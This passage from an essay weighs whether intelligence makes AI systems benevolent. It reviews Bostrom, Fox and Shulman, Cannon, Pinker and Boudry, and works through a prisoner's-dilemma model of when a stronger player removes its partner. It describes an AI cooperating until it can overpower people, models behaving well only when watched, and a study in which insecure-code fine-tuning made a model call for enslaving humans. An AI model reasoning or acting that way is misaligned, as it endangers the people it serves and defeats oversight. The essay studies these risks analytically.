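If he is right, conscripts in the highest and lowest bands of the Swedish test have much the same capacity for pity and shame. The Swedish data show what happens when test scores vary while that capacity stays roughly constant, so they contain almost no information about intelligence without it.

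Some people's brains do seem to respond differently to what others feel. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain regions involved in the offenders' own feelings responded less than the same regions did in other men. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. The offenders could apparently empathize but did not do so automatically. This is one small study, but it suggests that even a human brain can understand suffering without being moved by it.

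In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks readers to picture every possible mind as a point in a space, with all human minds in one small cluster. The political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical in design. He thinks an AI could have less human motives than an alien would, because an alien would have evolved and would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, while an AI need not care about any of these.

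In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) reply to Hall's claim about crime that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain why people with high IQs commit fewer crimes. They also suggest that the inference feels natural because people like intelligence and tend to assume that someone with one quality they like has others. This tendency could partly explain why Myers and Everett later found that people expected a machine to become kinder merely because it had become better at achieving its goals.

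These arguments show that a machine could lack whatever makes intelligent people behave well, though developers might build something similar into it, deliberately or by accident.

### Bostrom on intelligence and final goals

Bostrom bases the orthogonality thesis on his definition of intelligence as skill at planning. He argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, so a machine that excels at such searches could use them to calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on a beach.

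Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine might not discover moral truths or act on them. If David Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, a machine could know every moral truth and have no motive to act on any of them. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume, though. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, a stronger desire could outweigh them, or a machine could be brilliant at planning without ever acquiring them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could show great intelligence in moving all his suffering to Tuesdays.

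Bostrom thinks a machine that starts with a strange goal is generally unlikely to grow out of it, because changing a goal usually makes the original one harder to achieve. Someone who wants to save the rainforest, for example, has a reason to refuse a pill that would make them want to cut it down. He allows some exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or it might already want to become more compassionate. A machine could become better in either way, but it would need partners whose trust is worth having or an initial wish to be compassionate.

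### Three routes to benevolence, and Cannon's reply

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence could make a machine treat people well. The machine might find that good behaviour serves its own goals, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that none of these is likely to be enough unless designers deliberately prepare for it.

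Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, heard Fox present the argument and responded to it. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports Fox as saying that good behaviour benefits you only when others can monitor, reward and punish you, which people may be unable to do to a superintelligence. He gave the treatment of horses as an example. Fox also said that a machine with a simple goal might consume things that humans value, and that a complicated goal would probably not include us either, because humans can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms.

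Cannon accepts that designers should build benevolence in and not wait for it to appear, but he questions several of Fox's arguments:

- **Animals.** He thinks Fox overlooks the growing influence of the animal rights movement. The movement is real, but the number of animals on factory farms has grown alongside it.
- **Self-defeating goals.** A machine that destroys the conditions for pursuing its goal doesn't seem very intelligent to Cannon. He asks how it could win at chess if it had eradicated everything that makes chess possible. This would protect whatever the goal requires. But a machine can play chess against another machine, so the goal doesn't require people.
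- **Flexible goals.** Fox thought a superintelligence would not have the conflicting goals that lead people to change over time. Cannon replies that existing programs already balance competing goals, and he is right that this was a weak point. Language models have since made it weaker, because they follow instructions from developers and users that often conflict. A conflict between goals can produce a compromise, but the compromise will include human welfare only if one of the goals does.
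- **Evolutionary pressure.** Cannon doubts that a superintelligence could last if it did not respond to the pressures that have made humans more benevolent. He also wonders whether any civilization could survive long enough to go beyond human abilities without becoming kinder first.

Cannon's last and most important point is that if every member of a civilization could destroy it, only a very peaceful civilization would survive for long. But this would not make our own civilization likely to survive, and only those able to destroy it would need to be peaceful. Hall had already noted that the pressure to be peaceful may disappear when one AI becomes far more capable than everyone else.

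### Whether reflection would make a machine kinder

Many people become kinder as they learn more and think about their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this about at least some humans in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website of their 2025 book. They call it a contingent fact, meaning that it could have been otherwise.

They explain it with two levels of preference. A first-order preference is something you want, such as another drink. A second-order preference is a preference about your own wants, such as wishing you didn't crave the drink. When people reflect, their second-order preferences help determine which wants they keep. A man with a bad temper who wishes he were gentler may gradually become so. Without that wish, the same reflection might only make him better at choosing when to lose his temper.

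Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with strange preferences at both levels. Its goals might shift as it becomes smarter, but not in the direction that human goals shift as people mature. They imagine a machine that wants only to make tiny cubes of titanium and judges each possible action by how many cubes will result. It would not replace its goal with friendship or justice, because doing so would result in fewer cubes. Greater intelligence would make it better at producing them.

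The cube machine is a clear case because it has only one goal. They expect real AIs to have a jumble of competing drives, and what they say about those AIs is more prediction than proof. Drives produced by human writing and feedback might include a wish to be good. Whether they do depends on how the particular system was trained. Their main claim is that such a wish doesn't follow from the nature of intelligence.

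### Reasoners who care about themselves

In 2011 Pinker gave two conditions under which reason tends to oppose violence. Reasoners must care about their own well-being, and they must belong to a community of reasoners who can affect that well-being and follow one another's reasoning. Both are part of his argument about swapping pronouns, in which I can't give you reasons not to hurt me unless I mind being hurt, and I won't bother to give any unless you could hurt me.

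Pinker thinks the first condition is easy to meet because any product of natural selection, and any agent that has lasted long enough to reason at all, is likely to prefer living to dying. Bostrom disagrees about machines, since designers could build an AI that doesn't value its survival for its own sake. Such an AI would usually still have a reason to survive, but only because it must exist to finish its task. Software can also copy itself. An AI with a backup might not mind losing one body, and it would have little interest in a rule against destroying things that have no backup.

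In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Boudry (2025) thinks machines without self-interest are both possible and desirable. Natural selection produces selfish creatures because they compete blindly for survival. He argues that AI systems are more like dogs, because humans decide which systems to develop and release, and mostly choose friendly ones. Dogs still have some wolf traits, but an AI has no wild ancestor, so it need not resist being switched off.

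Boudry's and Pinker's arguments can't both reassure us about the same AI. An AI with no interest in its own well-being would have no selfish reason to attack us, but it also couldn't start from its own wish to avoid being harmed and arrive at a general rule against harming others. Whether it behaved well would depend on the goals people gave it.

Boudry was replying to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish and deceptive AIs. Boudry answers that customers want safe products, and that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely. But an airline's customers are usually among those at risk in a crash, whereas an AI can harm other people while being useful to the company that runs it. Boudry agrees that AIs could become very dangerous if they competed freely and the most ruthless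 ones reproduced. They would then meet Pinker's first condition, but they would also acquire the motives that make people violent.

### When one player can remove the other

Pinker's second condition is about power, and the prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters. In the earlier game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner could retaliate only by defecting for ever, and a selfish player cooperated if the chance *δ* of another round was at least 0.5.

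Now give one player another option. By defecting, the stronger player can also remove the partner from the game, take over the partner's resources and earn 4 in every later round. Cooperating for ever is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*) on average. Removing the partner is worth 5 now and 4 in each later round, or 5 + 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*). The threshold becomes

(5 − 3) / (5 − 4) = 2,

and a probability can't be 2. A selfish player will remove the partner however likely another round is.

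Patience gives the stronger player more reason to remove its partner. With a 0.75 chance of another round, the stronger player expects 12 points from cooperating and 17 from removing the partner. With a 0.99 chance, it expects 300 and 401. Foresight helped the high scorers in the Warwick experiments because their partners could retaliate later, whereas a player with foresight in this game has more reason to attack because it can expect to keep the partner's resources. Bostrom makes the same point about a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that helped, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

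A risk of failure can restore cooperation. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that if it fails both players defect from then on and earn 1 a round. The attacker's average in later rounds is then 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold is

2 / (4 − 3*p*).

With a one-in-three chance of success, a selfish player cooperates if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. If the chance of success is above two thirds, the player won't cooperate, however likely another round is. People are therefore safer while they can resist, but greater intelligence would probably raise the chance of success.

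Concern for the partner also restores cooperation, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to resist. If the stronger player values each of the partner's points at *w* of its own, cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w* a round, and the player prefers it if

*w* ≥ (2 − *δ*) / 3.

In a very long game, a *w* of just over one third is enough, even if removal is certain to succeed. This is why the difference between benevolence and behaving well for gain matters so much for AI, since the two lead to different behavior when one side becomes strong enough.

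The model is crude. Real conflict destroys resources, and a machine might be unsure for a long time whether it would win. It might also gain far more or far less than 4 by removing us.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

A world run by AIs could be very cooperative and still exclude humans. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, makes this point about Sumner's optimism in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025). He divides the optimistic view into two claims. The first is that the world will belong to beings who cooperate, partly because their ethics are at least as advanced as ours, and the second is that they will cooperate with humans.

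McCluskey gives the first claim a probability of more than 90 per cent. He thinks economic history and biology both support it, and his biological example is that single cells came to cooperate in larger bodies. His estimate may be too high, since a single dominant AI would have nobody it needed to cooperate with. The example of cells also shows how the two claims differ, because the cells in a body cooperate extremely well with each other and some of them kill bacteria.

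He is much less sure of the second claim. We judge the growth of moral concern by our present standards, so the record would look just as good if we had only been following fashions. He suspects that people have extended concern to others mainly when doing so required little sacrifice or was useful, and only modestly out of principle. For example, his impression is that rising human intelligence has not improved how people treat cats or chickens, though rising wealth has helped a little.

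Even a friendly AI might treat us in ways we would not choose. McCluskey compares humans under AI to modern children, whose parents, to keep them safe, let them roam far less than earlier generations did.

His point about wealth could be good news, because a very rich machine might lose little by leaving people alone. In the game above, suppose that removing the partner raised the stronger player's income from 3 points a round to only 3.003. In a very long game, a *w* of one thousandth would then be enough to protect the partner. So an AI that cared about humans only slightly might spare us if it had almost nothing to gain from our land, energy and raw materials. But if *w* were zero, the stronger player would remove the partner for any gain at all. Much therefore depends on whether the machine cares about us a little or not at all, which we can't learn from data on crime and IQ.

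### Learning from human writing

The best reason to expect human findings to apply to AI is that today's systems learn first from text written mostly by people, so they are not random points in Bostrom's space of minds. Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of this text. To predict how a letter of condolence continues, a model has to learn a good deal about grief and kindness. Hall expected AIs to consist of human ideas, and language models come closer to that than most researchers expected when he wrote.

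Bostrom allows for something like this in what he calls inheritance, one of his ways of predicting a superintelligence's motives. A machine copied from a human brain might keep that person's values, though he warns that copying or enhancing the mind could corrupt them. A language model is trained on human writing rather than copied from a brain, but it may still inherit some of the links between human traits.

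There is some evidence that the human findings apply to artificial minds. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples did not mention ethics. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of unrelated questions, including answers that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned from human writing that someone who secretly sabotages a customer is likely to be bad in other ways too.

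This supports the case for transfer because it suggests that training a model to be honest in one kind of task could make it behave better in others. It also shows that a small amount of training was enough to make the model behave worse. Human writing includes murderers' diaries and swindlers' pitches, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to continue those too. The model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later training affects which of them it imitates.

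A model might also produce human words by unfamiliar means. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against picturing AI either as a person or as a runaway lawnmower. They expect trained systems to work in "a new, weird way". This raises the same problem as language skill and age. Gentle words usually go with gentle feelings in a person because the same brain produces both, but in a model they may go with something else, and the link could break in situations that the training text never described. Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that it will break, and researchers can look for such failures in existing models.

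Developers also increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of doing a task and training strengthens those that score well. The more of its abilities a system acquires this way, the less its habits need to resemble ours. Boudry would answer that developers choose the scores and can select for friendliness, as breeders do with dogs. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is an example. But Boudry also quotes Darwin's remark that breeders can act only on traits they can see. A developer who keeps the models that appear well behaved will also keep any that have learned to behave well only when watched.

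Suppose a superintelligence fully inherits the values of an ordinary decent person. Most decent people eat factory-farmed chicken, and few have ever held power over others who couldn't resist. The machine would be far more intelligent than anyone in the human data and more powerful than any ruler in history. Its kindness would also have come from what people wrote and how they trained it. An equally intelligent machine trained differently would not share that kindness, so the first machine's kindness would not show that intelligence makes minds benevolent.
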